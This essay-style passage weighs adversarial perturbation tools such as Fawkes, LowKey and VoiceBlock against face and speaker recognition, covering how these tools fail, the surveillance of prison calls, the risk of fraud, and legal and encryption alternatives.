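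One way to defeat a privacy tool is to train the recognition system on the tool's own output. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered a public set of faces with the photo-altering tools Fawkes and LowKey, then trained a face recognition network to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. The network's error rate was then no higher for people who had used the tools than for anyone else. Models trained to remove alterations can similarly defeat the protection on some altered speech.

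The other way to defeat the tools was to wait for newer recognition networks. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, significantly raised the error rate only on the network it had targeted. An updated version in April 2021 fooled several networks but not MagFace, a method published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed on a network adapted from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. None of these networks had any training against the tools. Switching to a better tool didn't protect users either. When half of a person's photos had the old Fawkes alteration and half had the new one, the error rate was only 6%, even on a network that the new version alone could fool completely.

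CLIP also has weaknesses, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that someone could design a new alteration to exploit them, but it would protect only future photos. Networks can therefore still depend on details that people don't notice, even when every old alteration fails.

An operator might hesitate to adopt a more robust network if it made more mistakes on ordinary photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by running the accurate network first and the robust one only when the first had low confidence, which happened with fewer than 2% of ordinary photos. A prison could likewise run a more robust voice recognition system only on calls that its usual software can't match.

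Supporters of evasion have two replies. One is that protection may not need to last. A person arranging a demonstration for Saturday may need only a week, though a source who leaked documents may need decades. How long protection must last also depends on how long the operator keeps the audio. New York's prison department required Securus to archive every call for a year and to keep flagged calls for the life of the contract, according to The Intercept (2019), while an official at the Alachua County jail in Florida said that Securus would keep its voiceprints permanently. ICE told potential vendors that it hadn't yet set a retention period for voice profiles, which left callers with no deletion date to plan around.

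The other reply comes from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues themselves, who argue that evasion differs from altering photos in advance because the operator has to commit to a defence and the evader can then adapt. This is true if a bank scores a call once and deletes it. If the operator stores the call, the speaker has to commit first and the operator can adapt later, as with an altered photo that has already been posted. Adapting also requires knowing whether the last attempt worked, which a monitored caller seldom does.

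### Which lessons from faces apply to voices

Wenger and colleagues point out that a face stays recognisable for most of a person's adult life, so a tool has to hide the same face from many operators for many years. None of the tools they surveyed offered strong long-term protection. Almost the same problem applies to voices, which also change slowly, though illness and age affect them.

The critique applies most directly to *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, in which people alter voice clips before uploading them. Like a Fawkes user, the speaker must choose the alteration first, and the operator can wait for a better tool to remove it. A single unaltered photo significantly weakened the protection that face tools gave, and one unaltered clip, perhaps posted by a friend, might weaken a voice's protection in the same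 way.

The lesson about clean photos does not apply to altered calls, because an evader assumes that the operator already has a good voiceprint. Callers also have an advantage over people walking past a camera. Callers using their own computer can alter every second of their speech and change the method for the next call. People on the street have to wear makeup, a mask or printed glasses, which others notice.

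In another respect, voices are harder to protect than faces, because the words spoken on a call may include the speaker's name, and the phone network records the numbers at both ends.

Wenger and colleagues also note that most face tools assume an operator who searches everyone and has no special interest in the user. VoiceBlock makes the same assumption. A police force with one suspect can have a person listen to the calls, and a perturbation doesn't affect a human listener.

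### Partial protection

Even a weak alteration makes some searches fail, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that it can still be worse than nothing, because people who would otherwise have posted no photos may now post them in the false belief that they are safe. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, make the same criticism of tools meant to stop image generators from copying an artist's style. These tools had been downloaded millions of times, and simple measures such as enlarging the image with ordinary software weakened them badly.

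VoiceBlock's results on the unfamiliar network give a rough estimate of when false confidence outweighs the benefit. The network identified the speaker in 96% of unaltered recordings and 35% of altered ones. If each sensitive call were one recording, a person would expect about 1.9 identifications from two unaltered calls, but 3.5 if the tool reassured them enough to make ten altered calls. They would be worse off if they made more than about 2.7 times as many calls as before (0.96 / 0.35). Someone who has to call anyway, such as a mother whose son is in prison, gains from any reduction in the identification rate.

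But altered audio can attract attention, as the callers in Yemen found. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a detector that caught 99.8% of photos altered by Fawkes or LowKey, and warned that police might single out people who used these tools. Detectors for altered speech raise more false alarms. A flag would also be weaker evidence of evasion if many people altered their calls for ordinary reasons, but the first people to use a voice-altering tool wouldn't have that protection.

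Whether partial protection is worthwhile therefore depends on the consequences of being identified. Someone who merely dislikes having their voice catalogued loses little if the system still recognizes them in one call in three, but partial protection is not reliable enough for a source who could go to prison after a single match.

### Whether people should have such tools

O'Reilly and colleagues built VoiceBlock to counter mass surveillance. US law permits monitoring foreigners' communications, which also collects Americans' calls without a warrant, and some of those calls have turned up in ordinary criminal investigations. Before speaker recognition, someone had to listen to a recording to find out who was talking. O'Reilly and colleagues want to restore the natural limit they believe the cost of those listeners placed on surveillance. Since VoiceBlock leaves the voice recognisable to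 people, police with a warrant could still listen to a suspect's calls.

Prison calls show how strong that limit would be. GTL, a prison phone company, reported that it carried more than 4 billion minutes of calls in 2020. That is about 67 million hours, or a year's work for some 33,000 full-time listeners. GTL cites the volume to argue that prisons need software, because nobody could find evidence of crimes in so many calls by ear. Its product searches for the sounds of particular words, so hiding the speaker's identity wouldn't stop it. Only an attack on speech recognition might, and such an attack would hide threats as well as private conversations.

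Human listening also intrudes on privacy. Timothy Edgar, a former White House adviser on intelligence, told The Intercept in 2018 that speaker recognition can protect bystanders' privacy, because analysts who can pick out one person's voice don't have to listen to everyone else. But an agency that wants to find every call by one person has a reason to collect everybody's calls.

The case against evasion is strongest when someone is in danger, such as a witness whom a prisoner threatens by phone using someone else's PIN. The witness may not report the call, and investigators may learn of it only if software detects that the voice doesn't match the PIN. Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society, a critic of voice databases, accepted that monitoring has some value, because prisoners sometimes steal PINs or threaten one another's families for money.

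However, the prisoner making the threat is usually the person least able to use evasion software, because he doesn't control the phone. The people he calls could run it on their own devices, but hiding their voices does little to conceal his. Some of them may be accomplices, but most are probably relatives and friends. McCormack, in *NY Prisons are Recording, Tracking Incarcerated Peoples’ Children and Lawyers*, objects that New York's system covers people outside prison, including children, without their informed consent, simply because a prisoner phoned them.

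The concern that evasion could help fraudsters is harder to dismiss. O'Reilly and colleagues reply that VoiceBlock wouldn't get an impostor past a human check, because the impostor would still sound like themselves, and that voice cloning would work better. This addresses fraud against voice verification but not the evasion of watchlists. A known fraudster who has a customer's password could use evasion to avoid a match with the bank's list of fraudsters, and a call-centre agent who has never heard either person wouldn't notice anything wrong.

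Wenger and colleagues point out that evasion can also harm people who never used it. If a system mistakes the person evading it for somebody else, police may arrest the wrong person.

The dispute depends largely on whether anyone can tell the frightened relative from the fraudster. An evasion program can't, since it works the same for both. A court deciding whether to grant a warrant at least has to look at the reasons for the search.

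### Other protections

For this reason, among others, many critics of surveillance prefer legal limits. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people's only real hope against face recognition is legislation. Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, also finds policy a better solution in many cases, but sees a use for evasion as protest. Members of London's Dazzle Club walked through the city in makeup designed to confuse face recognition, mainly to oppose its use by police, and a protest like this can succeed even if the cameras recognise everyone.

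| Protection | Who has to act | Can it cover recordings the operator already holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation or replaced voice | The speaker | No |
| Encrypted call | Both people on the call | No |
| Consent or warrant law | Lawmakers and courts | Yes, if it restricts their use or requires deletion |
| Recording less, or deleting sooner | The operator | Yes, by deletion |

Unlike evasion, a law can protect people whose voiceprints have already been collected. A rule requiring consent can force a company to delete the voiceprints it holds, and no later software can recover a voice from a deleted file. Illinois's law partly works this way, and the suits against Otter, Microsoft and Meta are testing how far it reaches. But it binds private companies, while the largest archives may belong to prisons and intelligence agencies. Consent also means little when prisoners who refuse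 lose their phone calls. In 2019 David Weprin, a New York state legislator, asked the prison department to let people with legitimate concerns decline enrolment and keep their phone access. The acting commissioner didn't immediately agree, and noted that prisoners could still make unmonitored calls to their lawyers. Greco argued that searching for the voices of people outside should require a warrant. Laws also depend on someone discovering a breach, which is difficult when the operator works in secret.

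Encryption protects a call better than a perturbation does against someone tapping the line, because they can't analyse the audio, now or later, unless they break the encryption. It doesn't help against the other person on the call, a meeting assistant that a participant invited, or a prison that runs the phone system. *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) distinguishes confidentiality, which keeps others from getting the data, from privacy, which limits what they can infer about the speaker once they have it. Trevor Timm of the Freedom of the Press Foundation warned in 2018 that televisions, headphones and hacked phones can pick up a voice before it is encrypted.

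Collecting less data avoids most of these problems, but speakers can rarely insist on it. *VoiceMask* (2017) reported that Apple kept Siri commands for 24 months and that Google by default kept everything people said to its assistant. People can stop using such a service, and Smart describes "data strikes", in which many users together withhold their data to pressure a company. But a prisoner who wants to call his family cannot choose another phone company.

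Hiding a voice protects the speaker's identity only if nothing else reveals it. The speaker's words may give them away, and the caller's number may be enough by itself. O'Reilly and colleagues accept this when they describe speaker recognition as a tool for cases where identifying metadata is missing. A woman who phones her son's prison from her usual number gains almost nothing from hiding her voice in that call. Changing her number alone isn't enough either, because NSA analysts used voices to link people to earlier calls made from other numbers. To stay anonymous, she would have to hide her voice, use a number that nobody could trace to her, and avoid saying anything that would identify her.
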